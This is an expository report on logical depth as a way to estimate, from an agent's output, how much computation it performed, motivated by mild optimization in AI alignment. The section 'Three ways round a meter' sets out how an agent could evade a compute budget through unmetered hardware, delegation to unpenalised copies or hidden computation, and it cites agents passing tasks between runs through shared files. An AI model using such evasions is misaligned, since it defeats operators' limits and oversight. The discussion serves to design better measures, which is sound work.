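# Logical depth as a measure of the computation embodied in an agent's outputs

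## Why try to measure an agent's effort from its results?

Logical depth is roughly the time a computer needs to generate an object from a near-shortest description of it. The concept comes from algorithmic information theory, the branch of computer science that studies objects through the programs that can produce them. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, set it out in a 1988 paper because he wanted a measure that would distinguish a human body from a gas or a perfect crystal. Logical depth could also be used to judge how hard a computing agent has worked, by estimating how much computation its output requires.

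Effort here means the number of computation steps an agent performs, which can differ from the number its result requires. A process-based measure records effort while the agent works, for example as processor time, energy or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). A result-based measure estimates effort from what the agent produced, without observing how the agent produced it. Very little published work uses logical depth in this second way, and much of the assessment therefore has to rely on the theorems. Steps marked "derived here" have no published source.

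### Mild optimization

Interest in limiting an agent's effort comes largely from AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what their makers intend. Mild optimization means pursuing a goal adequately without searching for the most extreme way to satisfy it. *Mild optimization*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives the standard example of a system asked to paint one car pink. A mild system paints the car and stops. A maximising system may carry on, even if it scores 1 for at least one pink car and 0 otherwise, because it can never be certain of success. It ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance, and turning more of the world into pink cars might raise the probability by that much. Accepting any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95 allows the modest plan, but it also allows the extreme one. plex and TurnTrout (2020), in a short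 wiki definition, present mild optimization as a way to mitigate Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop reflecting what people wanted once someone optimises it hard.

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, an exploratory post, uses a toy model to illustrate why a limit on effort would help. A machine sells tickets for c each, every ticket carries a random number between 0 and 1, and the player may cash in only the best one. If tickets are free, the player should keep buying forever. Otherwise, a player whose best ticket is m gains (1 − m)²/2 on average from buying another, before subtracting its cost, and should stop once m exceeds 1 − √(2c). At a cost of 0.02, the stopping point is 0.8, which takes five tickets on average to reach. At a cost of 0.0002, it is 0.98, which takes fifty (the figures are derived here from the model).

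The same reasoning applies if the tickets are candidate plans and the price is the computation needed to evaluate one. An agent penalised for its own thinking will settle for a good enough plan while still maximising expected utility, with the penalty included. The post's author does not expect a straightforward version of this to produce stable mild optimization, and points out that a real penalty would probably also apply to the computation needed to carry a plan out, which would push the agent towards simple plans as well as less deliberation.

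### What operators meter today

Operators of language models mostly measure usage in tokens. Anthropic's *Task budgets* documents a feature, introduced in 2026, that lets the operator set a token allowance for everything the model Claude does in response to one user message, including thinking and tool use. Claude receives a running countdown, but the allowance is advisory, and a separate hard limit applies to each request. A second setting, effort, controls how thoroughly Claude reasons. Anthropic describes it as a behavioural signal, not a strict budget.

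OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens, which a model produces while working towards an answer, at the same rate as visible output. Customers see only the number of reasoning tokens, which ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands depending on the problem, and not the reasoning itself. They can cap the total to control what they spend.

These counts are useful for controlling bills, but they may not track computation well. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on the work behind intelligent behaviour, treats tokens and money as practical proxies whose relation to counted work depends on the implementation. Anthropic's worked example shows one reason. Claude audits a code repository on an allowance of 100,000 tokens and uses 19,000, of which 4,000 are text returned by two calls to a command-line tool. The count leaves out the computation that the tool performs. It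 follows from this counting rule that a command that ran for a day would use the same number of tokens as one that ran for a second, provided both printed the same text.

### Three ways round a meter

Suppose an operator bills an agent one cent per second of processor time for a job of 3.6 trillion steps. On a processor that performs a billion steps a second, the job takes an hour and costs $36. The agent has at least three ways to lower the bill without doing less work. The arithmetic and the method involving hardware are derived in this report, while the other two methods have some published basis.

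The same 3.6 trillion steps cost $3.60 on a chip ten times as fast and nothing on an unmetered machine.

The agent can delegate by spending a few seconds writing instructions and having another system do the job. According to Arbital's entry, building a second AI to optimise hard should not count as mild, however little effort the building took. A reader of *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* raised a harder case, in which the agent builds a copy of itself without the penalty on thinking. The post concedes that a good rule is hard to write, since it would have to count thinking done by the agent's delegates and successors against the agent without also counting all future human thought. Sunehag recounts a real incident close to delegation, from July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents, across hundreds of separate runs, used shared files as message boards and passed findings and tasks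 to later runs. A budget set for each run would not have reflected the size of the joint project (derived here).

The agent can compute somewhere the meter does not cover, such as in a process that the operator records as data loading, or in a physical system that it has set up to do the calculation. A related concern on Arbital is about "daemons", optimising processes that arise inside an agent or in its surroundings. The proposal there is that their optimising power should also count against the agent.

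One response is to measure a broader resource. Another reader of the post on embedded agents suggested measuring an agent's use of negentropy, roughly the physical capacity for irreversible work, instead of computation time or energy. This would capture effort in more places, but it would still measure the process, and someone would have to observe every place where the agent might use negentropy.

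### Reading effort from the result

The alternative to watching an agent work is to examine what it produces. According to Sunehag, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that roughly 10,000 agents had used about 130 billion output tokens over 88 hours to produce a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Outsiders have to rely on the company for those figures, but anyone can study the proof. If the proof contained evidence of the computation used to produce it, outsiders could check the effort without access to the logs.

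The three evasions then become tests for any such measure:

- *Faster hardware:* its value should not fall because the agent ran the same computation on a quicker or unmetered machine.
- *Delegation:* work that another system did at the agent's request should still register.
- *Hidden computation:* steps that the agent took out of the meter's reach should leave a trace in what it produced.

There is some reason for optimism about the first two tests, because a file is the same whoever made it and whatever chip it was made on. The hidden-computation test looks harder, because an agent may think at length and output very little.

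Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* already offers a different kind of result-based measure. It takes an agent's preferences and counts how many possible outcomes are at least as good, by those preferences, as the one achieved. The smaller their share of all possible outcomes, the greater the optimization power. This measures how improbable the success was, but not the effort behind it. A comment on *optimization power as divergence from default trajectories* illustrates this with two agents that each choose one of 2ᴺ strings of bits. One always outputs zeros, while the other outputs the solution to a computationally hard cryptographic puzzle. Both narrow the possibilities by exactly N bits, even though the second needs far more computation.

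Two earlier alignment proposals used logical depth as a goal rather than as a measure of how much computation an agent has done. *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence* proposed that a very powerful system maximise it, in the hope of preserving human history. The revised version, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, gave the objective as g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h), where D is logical depth, u describes the universe and h describes humanity at the time the objective is set.

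No publication up to late 2026 appears to propose logical depth as a way to measure an agent's effort after the fact. *Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025) and *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric* (2026) relate logical depth to the number of inference steps between a set of stored facts and a conclusion, and under their assumptions the two agree up to constant factors. Sunehag comes closest. He extends logical depth to the least work a given system needs for a given task, but he counts that work from the operations of the running system rather than from its results.

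### Programs, descriptions and K(x)

All these measures rest on one older idea, the length of an object's shortest description. Any digital object, whether a proof, a picture or a record of the state of a factory, can be written as a string of bits, and so can any program. The definition uses one fixed universal computer, called the reference machine, which can run any program if given suitable instructions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine output x and halt.

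A program can always contain x verbatim with an instruction to print it, so K(x) is never much more than the length of x. A string with no description appreciably shorter than itself is incompressible. Most strings are incompressible because there are too few short programs to describe them all. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs shorter than n − 20 bits, so less than one string in a million compresses by more than 20 bits.

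The choice of reference machine changes K(x) by at most an additive constant. Bennett (1994) explains in *Complexity in the Universe* that a program for one machine will run on another if it has a fixed prefix telling the second machine to simulate the first. The two values of K(x) therefore differ by at most the length of the longer of the two prefixes needed to simulate each machine on the other, whatever x is. A constant of a few thousand bits hardly matters for an object of a billion bits, but it can dominate the value for a short answer. Someone who chooses the machine after seeing x can also pick one with x built in, so that a one-bit program outputs x. Anyone measuring an agent's effort would therefore have to fix the reference machine in advance and not let the agent choose it (derived here).

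Conditional complexity, written K(x|y), lets the program read a second string y free of charge and counts only the bits that the shortest such program needs to produce x. For an agent, y might be the problem statement, or the state of the world before the agent started. Conditioning on y excludes information the agent copied from it. For example, if the agent copies a million random bits from a public archive, K(x) is about a million, but K(x|archive) is only the length of a pointer to those bits in the archive, plus a constant.

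Three strings show what K measures.

| String | Shortest description | K(x), roughly | Generating it from that description |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | "Print 0 a million times" | 20 bits for the number, plus a constant | A simple loop |
| A million coin flips | Almost certainly the flips themselves | 1,000,000 bits | Copying |
| A million digits of pi | A method for computing pi, and where to stop | 20 bits for the number, plus a somewhat larger constant | A long calculation, by known methods |

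The 1988 abstract, reproduced in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), puts the zeros and the random sequence together as intuitively trivial and sets the digits of pi apart, as containing internal evidence of a "nontrivial causal history". K sorts them quite differently. It puts the coin flips far above the other two, though no work went into their pattern, and it barely separates pi from the zeros. Bennett concludes that algorithmic information is best understood as a measure of randomness. (He is careful about pi, incidentally. Nobody has proved that its digits lack a short, fast program.)

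If K were used to measure effort, an agent could thus raise its score by padding its output with noise. Conditioning on the earlier world state does not help, because that state does not contain the fresh coin flips. Conditional complexity can also be low when the effort is high, as an example of Sunehag's shows. Let y be a number n together with a checking program that accepts exactly one string of n bits, and let x be that string. A short fixed program finds x by trying every candidate, so K(x|y) stays below a constant however large n is. Yet trying the candidates in order may take 2ⁿ tests, about a trillion when n is 40. Each bit of the answer given as a hint halves that search, and a cleverer method might avoid much of it, but K(x|y) does not reflect any of this. A string of forty zeros also has a complexity of only a few bits beyond a constant, though printing it takes just forty steps.

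## What is logical depth?

Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), ignores running time, as Andrei Kolmogorov pointed out in the 1965 paper that introduced it. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) quotes the paper's closing remarks, where he said he expected to prove that some objects have very short programs but can be reconstructed from short programs only by unrealistically long computations. He planned to study the time-bounded complexity Kᵗ(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. As t grows, Kᵗ(x) falls until it equals K(x).

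Kolmogorov published no further papers on the subject. Bennett studied the same trade-off, but instead limited the length of the program and asked how quickly it could produce x. In a blog post, *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), he justifies this approach by arguing that if the shortest program for an object is its most plausible explanation, then that program's running time is the number of steps in the object's most plausible history.

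### Bennett's four definitions

The simplest definition, which Bennett considered first in 1988, is the running time of the shortest program for x. This value is unstable when a slow program is only slightly shorter than a fast one. Suppose, for illustration, that a program containing x verbatim has 1,000,050 bits and prints it in a few million steps, while the shortest program for x has 1,000,047 bits and runs for a trillion steps. The depth of x is then a trillion steps. A small change to x that made only the slow program longer, by four bits, would reduce the depth to a few million. Changing the reference machine can have the same effect because it also changes program lengths.

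Bennett's remedy was to allow some slack. He admitted every program up to s bits longer than the shortest and took the least running time among them. The number s is the significance level. If U is the reference machine, |p| the length of a program p and T(p) the number of steps it runs, this near-shortest version of depth is

min{T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s}.

Depth can also be defined as the smallest t for which Kᵗ(x) ≤ K(x) + s. In the example, any s of 3 or more gives a depth of a few million steps both before and after the change. Several later papers use this version, including *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) and *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020). If the time t is fixed instead, the number of extra bits, Kᵗ(x) − K(x), is called computational depth.

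The near-shortest version also has a weakness, because it considers only the best single program. Suppose the shortest program for x has 1,000 bits and is slow, but about a billion (2³⁰) different programs of 1,030 bits all produce x quickly. At s = 20, x is deep, since no fast program is short enough to qualify. But if the machine were fed random bits, it would run the slow program with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and one of the fast programs with probability 2³⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰³⁰, which is also 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. So x is as likely to be produced quickly as slowly (the figures are again derived here). Bennett calls such objects "deterministically deep but probabilistically shallow" and says that they are possible but that nobody has proved any exist.

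The probability version deals with this by counting all the programs together. It needs a machine on which no program is the beginning of another, so that the chances of hitting the various programs add up to at most 1. A program of length l then has probability 2⁻ˡ. The algorithmic probability P(x) is the total for all programs that output x, and Pₜ(x) is the total for those that do so within t steps. The depth of x is

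the smallest t for which Pₜ(x)/P(x) ≥ 2⁻ˢ.

At s = 20, x is deeper than t if the programs that finish within t steps contribute less than about a millionth of P(x). Bennett compares this to a statistical test that rejects the hypothesis that x arose in t steps or fewer because that origin is less likely than a fair coin landing tails s times in a row. According to Semenov and colleagues, the idea first appeared in print in this form when the mathematician Gregory Chaitin quoted Bennett in a 1977 paper.

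Bennett's final definition goes back to single programs, but it compares each program with its own shortest description and not with the shortest program for x:

Dₛ(x) = min{T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(p) + s}.

A program qualifies under this incompressibility version if it can't be compressed by more than s bits. If x is deeper than t, every program that outputs x within t steps is more than s bits longer than necessary. Bennett interprets those extra bits as ad hoc assumptions that any account of a quicker origin for x would require.

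The billion fast programs are no longer a problem. If all of them were compressible by c bits, their compressed forms would also yield x, with about 2ᶜ times the probability, which for large c would exceed P(x). At least one fast program must therefore be nearly incompressible, and it makes x shallow. *On the rate of decrease in logical depth* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2017) uses this argument to prove one half of a theorem relating the probability and incompressibility versions. If programs that finish within d steps supply a fraction 2⁻ˢ of P(x), at least one of them is compressible by no more than about s bits. The other half is that if a program compressible by at most s bits outputs x in d steps, the programs that finish within d steps supply at least a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of P(x), where b is s + K(s) plus a constant. The K(s) term is small, at most about 14 bits plus a constant for s =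 100.

There is no equally close result for the near-shortest version. A program within s bits of the shortest one for x is compressible by at most s bits plus a constant, because any description of the program also describes x. So an object that is deep in the incompressibility version is also deep in the near-shortest version, apart from a constant shift in s. The converse would follow if −log Pₜ(x) were always close to Kᵗ(x), but Antunes, Souto and colleagues (2013), in *On the Logical Depth Function and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, call that a major open problem.

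All these versions count steps on the reference machine, so the depth depends on which machine is used. In Bennett's example, one machine needs t² + 4t + 23 steps to do what another does in t. The job of 3.6 trillion steps from the previous section would take the slower machine about 1.3 × 10²⁵ steps (derived here). Bennett reports that depth is independent of the machine only up to a polynomial in the running time and a small adjustment to s. Two people comparing depths would have to agree on a machine first or consider only very large differences.

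### Depth relative to a baseline

An agent starts with a problem statement and a world that already contains a good deal of finished work. Conditional depth leaves these out by supplying an object w, the baseline, free of charge:

Dₛ(x|w) = min{T(p, w) : U(p, w) = x and |p| ≤ K(p|w) + s}.

The program p can now read w as well as its own bits, and any part of p that a short program can compute from w counts as slack. If w contains a copy of x, a short program can copy it, so x is shallow relative to w however deep it is on its own.

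A baseline can also increase the depth, as an example derived here shows. Let w be the product of two random 1,024-bit primes and let x be the smaller prime. On its own, x is nearly incompressible, so a program that prints it verbatim is close to the shortest available, and x is shallow. If w is supplied, a short program can find x by factorising w, so K(x|w) is only a constant. The printing program is now compressible by about 1,000 bits minus that constant, so it no longer qualifies at s = 100. The conditional depth is then roughly the time needed to factorise w with at most about 100 bits of help, which is enormous with the methods in public use.

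However, nobody has proved that a fast method of factorising is impossible, and the same difficulty affects most practical examples. Semenov and colleagues observe that attempts to prove results about time-bounded complexity soon run into the P = NP question, the unsolved problem of whether every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find. They also describe a comparison made in 1979 by the computer scientist Leonard Adleman. The number 2¹³⁶ + 1 has a short description and is easy to compute from it, while a random number of similar size has no short description. A third number can be described briefly as "the largest prime factor of 2¹³⁶ + 1", but computing it from that description takes a lot of work.

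For an agent, w might be a puzzle and x its solution. The solution may look like noise by itself, but it can be deep relative to the puzzle. Conditional depth is therefore the more natural measure of effort, and anyone using it has to state the baseline as well as s.

### Zeros, coin flips and digits of pi

A million zeros are shallow. A loop that holds the count in binary prints them in a few million steps, and it is at most a few dozen bits longer than the shortest possible program. A million coin flips are almost certainly shallow too, for the opposite reason. No program is appreciably shorter than the one that contains the flips verbatim, and that program is fast. Antunes and colleagues put the depth of a random n-bit string at no more than a multiple of n log n steps once s reaches a constant, which for a million bits means something like 20 million. (The logarithm comes from the design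 of their reference machine, which has a fixed number of working tapes and pays a small penalty for simulating machines with more.)

Depth, unlike K, thus puts the zeros and the coin flips together, as Bennett wanted.

The digits of pi may be logically deep, but this is unproven. Grassberger (2012) notes in *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* that they look completely random by any statistical criterion, and that the first hundred are much easier to compute than digits 1,001 to 1,100. Bennett's example is the second million digits. The known short program for them computes two million digits and discards the first million, and no short program that is also fast is known.

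The digits of pi cannot be very deep, however (derived here). Mathematicians have short programs that compute N digits of pi in a time only slightly more than proportional to N, and an ordinary computer can produce two million digits within seconds. Once s is large enough to admit one of those programs, the program's running time is an upper limit on the depth. Pi may well be deeper than a string of zeros, but only by a modest factor.

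### Proof that very deep strings exist

Semenov and colleagues prove extreme depth without any assumption about pi or factorising. Their proof starts from a length n and a time limit T. There are too few programs shorter than n bits to print every n-bit string, so there is at least one n-bit string that none of them prints within T steps. Let x be the first such string in dictionary order.

This string has a short description. A program can run every program shorter than n bits for T steps, record their outputs, and print the first n-bit string not among them. Besides the fixed code for this procedure, it needs only the values of n and T. If T is a computable function of n, K(x) is at most a constant multiple of log n.

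Take n = 1,000 and T = 2¹⁰⁰, and assume that the whole search program, including the numbers 1,000 and 100, fits into 300 bits on the reference machine. The rest of the calculation is derived here:

- K(x) is at most 300, because the search program outputs x.
- A program within s bits of the shortest therefore has at most 300 + s bits.
- For any s up to 699, that is fewer than 1,000 bits, and every program for x of fewer than 1,000 bits runs for more than 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

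So the near-shortest depth of x exceeds 2¹⁰⁰ steps at every significance level up to 699. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would take about 40,000 years to run 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The search takes far longer, since it runs nearly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs for up to 2¹⁰⁰ steps each, or roughly 2¹¹⁰⁰ steps before overheads.

The argument has a gap for the incompressibility version. Every fast program for x has at least 1,000 bits, but there might be an enormous number of them, as in the example with a billion fast programs. Bennett avoids this problem by choosing the string according to its time-bounded probability. With the same figures as before, the probabilities of all 1,000-bit strings, counting only computations of at most T steps, add up to no more than 1. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such strings, so at least one has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ or less. Let x now be the first string with a probability this low,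 and assume again that 300 bits are enough to describe the search. The search program alone contributes at least 2⁻³⁰⁰ to P(x), so the fast programs contribute at most a fraction 2⁻⁷⁰⁰ of P(x). In the probability version, x is therefore deeper than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps for every s below 700. By the theorem of Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, the same holds in the incompressibility version for every s up to about 680 minus a constant.

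The result depends heavily on the assumption that the search program takes 300 bits. Bennett puts typical overheads at a few thousand bits, so he recommends longer strings. If the search program needed 3,000 bits, the argument would give no result for a 1,000-bit string, but a 10,000-bit string would still be deep in the near-shortest version at every s below 7,000.

Bennett's own construction uses a time limit of 2ᴺ for a string of N bits and gives about N/2 − log N − c bits of significance, where c is the length of the search program excluding N. With N = 10,000 and c = 3,000, that is nearly 2,000 bits. He describes the resources the search needs as "utterly nonphysical". The proof therefore shows that a string can have both a short description and extreme depth, but no agent could have computed the string it constructs.

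### The limit set by the output's own redundancy

A program that contains an object x verbatim can print it quickly, however deep x is. This program is slightly longer than x and can be compressed by roughly |x| − K(x) bits, the redundancy of x. Once the significance level s exceeds this redundancy by a small margin, the printing program qualifies and the depth of x falls to the time needed to print it. Antunes and colleagues put the margin at a multiple of log |x|.

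The first 1,000-bit string from the proof, the one chosen by program length, illustrates the effect. Suppose printing it verbatim takes a 1,050-bit program, with the extra 50 bits for the print instruction and a marker of the string's length. The ranges below were derived for this report and leave out search overhead.

| Significance level s | Near-shortest depth of the string |
|---|---|
| 0 to 299 | More than 2¹⁰⁰ steps, with no upper limit from this argument |
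| 300 to 699 | Between 2¹⁰⁰ and about 2¹¹⁰⁰ steps |
| 700 to 1,049 | At most about 2¹¹⁰⁰ steps, and possibly no more than printing time |
| 1,050 and above | At most printing time, about 10,000 steps |

Redundancy is necessary for depth but does not guarantee it. A string of a million zeros has almost a million bits of redundancy but is shallow. Another example is a string of n incompressible bits followed by n zeros, which *Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) discusses for a different purpose. This string has about n bits of redundancy, but a program can print the first half verbatim and produce the second with a loop. That program is fast and nearly as short as possible, so the string is shallow (derived here).

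Applying the measure to an agent's output requires choosing a significance level s. It should be large enough to make a quick origin implausible and to keep the reference machine's constants from mattering much, but it must stay below the output's redundancy. For some outputs, no s meets both conditions. A 40-bit answer has at most about 40 bits of redundancy, even when the problem is given as input that doesn't count toward program length, so it cannot be deep at s = 100. By Bennett's standard of a few thousand bits, even the 1,024-bit prime is too short to be a safe example.

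### How much one bit of slack can matter

Between these limits, depth sometimes falls gradually as s rises. In the earlier example, a checking program accepts exactly one 40-bit string. A program that outputs this string can store some of the string's bits as hints, and each stored bit makes the program about one bit longer. If no method is better than trying the candidates in order, each extra bit of slack therefore roughly halves the string's depth relative to the checking program (derived here, ignoring the overhead of storing the bits).

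The depth of other strings can be much more sensitive to s. Antunes and colleagues prove that the largest fall in depth when s rises by 1, taken over all n-bit strings and all s from 0 to n, grows with n faster than any computable function but more slowly than the Busy Beaver function. The Busy Beaver function of n is the longest finite running time of any program of at most n bits.

The proof starts from φ(n), the longest time that any n-bit string takes to emerge from its shortest program. If someone could compute φ(n), they could also compute K(x) for any n-bit string x, by running every program of up to about n bits for φ(n) steps and picking the shortest one that outputs x. No program can compute K(x) for every x, so φ(n) is uncomputable, and the same reasoning rules out any computable upper bound on it. The n-bit string whose shortest program is slowest has depth φ(n) when s is a small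 constant, and its depth falls to no more than printing time when s reaches about n. Since s gets there in about n one-bit increases, at least one of them must reduce the depth by about φ(n)/n or more. Like φ(n), φ(n)/n outgrows every computable function.

The theorem concerns the number of steps by which depth falls, which can be large even when the proportional fall is small. In the 1,000-bit example, the near-shortest depth drops from more than 2¹⁰⁰ steps to about 10,000 as s goes from 699 to 1,050. At least one of those 351 one-bit increases in s must remove more than 2⁹¹ steps, even though the same total drop could occur with each bit cutting depth by only about 16 per cent. The strings in the theorem also have extreme proportional falls. If a computable factor limited every fall, multiplying printing time by that factor about n times would give a computable upper limit on φ(n), but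 no such limit exists (both calculations are derived here).

The 2013 version of the paper stated a related result less carefully, describing the depth of a single string as changing from incomputable to computable when s rises by 1. But the depth of one string at one significance level is a number that some program prints, so it is always computable. The 2017 version avoids this problem by considering how the largest fall in depth grows with n.

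The result applies to the worst string of each length, and no published estimate shows how common such sudden falls are among proofs, designs or pieces of software. They could be rare, but depth is uncomputable, so an examiner has no general way to confirm that a particular output is free of them. A single figure such as "a depth of a trillion steps" therefore means little without s, and even with s it might not hold at s + 1. It would be safer to report the depth at several neighbouring levels and to fix s before seeing the output, so that an examiner couldn't choose s to get a high or low figure (derived here). *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* similarly treats sophistication, a related measure, as a function of the slack rather than a single number for each string.

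Some researchers convert running times to a much coarser scale. The Busy Beaver depth in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* is the complexity of the simplest number that is at least as large as the logical depth. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* describes the conversion as a way to bring astronomical running times back to the size of program lengths. The conversion almost removes the dependence on the reference machine, because values on different machines then differ by at most a constant, provided the depth is at least the length of the string. However, the scale would hide large differences in effort (derived here). An hour's work on an ordinary processor, at 3.6 trillion steps, would be almost indistinguishable from 2¹⁰⁰ steps, because it takes less than 2⁴² steps and the exponents 42 and 100 both need only a few bits to write down.

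## What does a deep object show about how it was made?

Bennett wanted a quantity that could rise only slowly, so that a large value would be evidence of a long history. His slow growth law shows that logical depth is such a quantity. A fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast process that involves chance can do so only with low probability. So if an agent starts with shallow materials and ends with a deep result, it has either performed a long computation or been very lucky.

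### The nutrient flask

Bennett's motivating case is a flask of sterile nutrient solution, which soon fills with bacteria if a single bacterium gets in but otherwise stays sterile. The second law of thermodynamics would allow the sterile solution to turn into bacteria, because it has more free energy (capacity for irreversible change) than the bacterial culture. Bennett concludes that something other than the second law must make this change so unlikely, and he proposes a "putative" slow growth law.

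Adding the seed bacterium barely changes the flask's free energy but greatly increases its organised complexity, which Bennett measures by logical depth. As the bacterium multiplies, free energy drops sharply but depth changes little, because a program that can generate one bacterium needs only a short, fast addition to make copies.

Someone who finds bacteria in the flask can therefore infer a long evolutionary history, but can't tell how long the culture took to grow. Bennett made a similar point about a beer-can pull-tab he found outside his conference hotel. He said the tab was so implausible except as a by-product of evolution that it had probably made the ground it lay on nearly as deep as the civilisation that produced the beer. To measure only what an agent has added, an examiner has to include the seed bacterium, or the civilisation, in the baseline.

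The law is a theorem for programs, but applying it to physical systems presumes that a computer can simulate physical processes without an enormous loss of speed.

### Proof for a deterministic process

The theorem is Bennett's, and this report derives a short version of the proof. Suppose x has depth d at significance level s. Then some program p outputs x in d steps and can be compressed by no more than s bits. Suppose also a program q turns x into y in t steps.

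A short fixed routine at the front combines the two programs into one, r. The routine runs p, passes x to q and outputs the result, y. Program r takes about d + t steps, and its length is |p| + |q| plus a constant for the routine.

It remains to show that r can't be much more compressible than p. Anyone with a short description of r could reconstruct r and read p off the end, so K(p) is at most K(r) plus a constant. Since p compresses by at most s bits, r compresses by at most s + |q| + c bits, where c combines the two constants. So r qualifies at that significance level, and

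D₍ₛ₊|q|₊c₎(y) ≤ Dₛ(x) + t,

apart from the time lost in running one program inside another.

For example, suppose x has a depth of a million steps at s = 100, q is 5,000 bits long and runs for a billion steps, and c is 3,000 bits. Then the depth of y at s = 8,100 is at most about 1.001 billion steps. If y were deeper than a trillion steps at that level, q could not have made it from x in a billion steps.

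The law limits the depth of y only at the increased significance level. At s = 100, the depth of y could be enormous even though q took only a billion steps, because q's 5,000 bits might include hints that a program without them could find only by a very long search.

In the extreme case, q contains y verbatim, so |q| exceeds the redundancy of y and the inequality is uninformative. A similar problem arises with large AI systems (derived here). A language model with 100 billion 8-bit parameters takes 800 billion bits to store. If those bits count as part of q, the law gives no useful limit for any output of ordinary size. An examiner could instead treat the parameters as part of x and let q be the short program that runs the model, but the starting object would then include the results of training and might already be deep.

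### Why the proof needs incompressible programs

The proof compares r with the shortest description of r. The near-shortest version of depth would instead require r to be almost as short as the shortest program for y, which there may be no reason to expect. If q reads a million-bit random string and discards most of it, the shortest program for y might be only 1,000 bits long, while r is over a million.

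The law could fail for the objects described earlier, which have many fast programs but no short fast one (derived here). Suppose the shortest program for y has 100,000 bits and is extremely slow, while 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ programs of 150,000 bits each produce y quickly. A typical one of these fast programs is nearly incompressible, and therefore shallow when treated as a string. In the near-shortest version, y is deep at every significance level below 50,000, so running the fast program would quickly turn a shallow string into a deep one, violating the law. The law holds in the incompressible version, because y is shallow there. Such objects may not exist, so this is only a possible failure.

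The probability version also obeys a slow growth law, but its guarantee is slightly looser. Bennett's margin is a polynomial in the running time and a constant plus a term of order log s in the significance level s. He preferred the incompressible version because, as Vereshchagin and Shen quote him, it "appears to yield a stronger slow growth property".

### How much luck can achieve

An agent that tosses coins might produce a deep object by luck, but the probability version limits the chance of this (the argument is derived here, and Bennett proved the law itself). When the reference machine is fed random bits, it has some probability of producing each object. For every object deeper than t steps at level s, programs that finish within t steps supply less than a fraction 2⁻ˢ of that probability. The probabilities of all objects add up to at most 1, so the chance that a random program produces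 even one of these deep objects within t steps is less than 2⁻ˢ.

Now let q be the agent's program, and let c be the length of the routine that runs it. The random bits begin with this routine and q with probability 2 to the power −(|q| + c), and the agent can use the remaining bits as its coin tosses. If the agent had a large chance of producing a deep object quickly, random programs would have too large a chance as well. The agent's own chance must therefore be less than

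2 to the power (|q| + c − s).

With |q| + c = 8,000 and s = 8,100, the formula limits the probability to 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10³⁰. At s = 8,000 or below, it sets no limit. The same argument applies to conditional depth if the agent starts with a baseline and the machine receives that baseline too.

*Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (Bienvenu and Porter, 2024) gives a short proof of the law for infinite sequences that also works with probabilities. The proof compares a string's probability when programs may run for any length of time with its probability under a process whose probabilities can be computed. A large ratio of the first to the second is a sign of depth. Bienvenu and Porter show that if a suitable computable process turns one string into another, the output can have a large ratio only if the input does too, up to a constant factor.

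An infinite sequence is strongly deep if, for every computable time limit, the extra program length needed to produce its first n bits within that limit grows without bound as n increases. Bennett showed that no computable sequence is strongly deep. Bienvenu and Porter later proved that the probability of computing one from random bits is zero, even with unlimited time.

The corresponding statement for a single time limit is false. A randomised procedure can, with positive probability, produce a sequence that needs at least some fixed number of extra bits under one chosen computable time limit. This result is closer to the practical case, because agents produce finite outputs and an examiner usually wants to know whether those outputs took more than a particular amount of work. It doesn't rule out agents making objects that are deep by any chosen standard, provided they can run for long enough.

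The standard example of strong depth is the sequence that records which programs halt. Juedes, Lathrop and Lutz explain in *Computational Depth and Reducibility* that its first n bits contain only about log n bits of information. Someone who knows how many of the first n programs halt can run them all until that many have stopped, and then fill in the sequence. But this may take longer than any computable function of n. The sequence is also useful, since someone who could consult it could solve every computable yes-or-no problem quickly. Juedes and colleagues prove that any sequence that gives comparably fast access to a non-negligible share of the computable sequences must be strongly deep.

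### A lower limit on effort, but no upper limit

Rearranging the inequality gives the inference about an agent:

t ≥ D₍ₛ₊|q|₊c₎(y) − Dₛ(x).

If x is shallow, the depth of y is approximately a lower bound on the number of steps that q took. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (Antunes, Matos and colleagues, 2008) describes depth as an unconditional lower bound on computation time from a given program, in the absence of auxiliary information. "Unconditional" means that the bound does not depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP, although finding the depth of a particular object may. The bound does not apply to an agent that already had the answer or a large hint, because either would be auxiliary information.

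An object's depth sets no upper limit on how much computation went into making it. An agent could compute for a year and then print a million zeros, or reach a deep result by a method a thousand times slower than necessary. Juedes and colleagues describe depth as computational work that has been added to an object's information and stored in its organisation. For an agent, that can only mean the work the result requires, because the agent could have wasted any amount of work and still produced the same output (derived here). Bennett uses an old rock as an example of a long history without depth. Its isotope ratios may show that it solidified billions of years ago, but the rock isn't deep if a computer could simulate its ageing quickly.

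The starting materials have to be shallow when taken together. In an example from Bennett, x is a deep string, r is a string of coin flips of the same length, and y has a 1 wherever x and r differ and a 0 elsewhere. Both r and y look like pure noise, and with high probability each is shallow. But comparing r with y recovers x in a single pass, so the pair is deep. An operator who gave an agent r and y, and checked each string separately, could wrongly credit the agent with all the work in x (derived here).

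### Significance as odds

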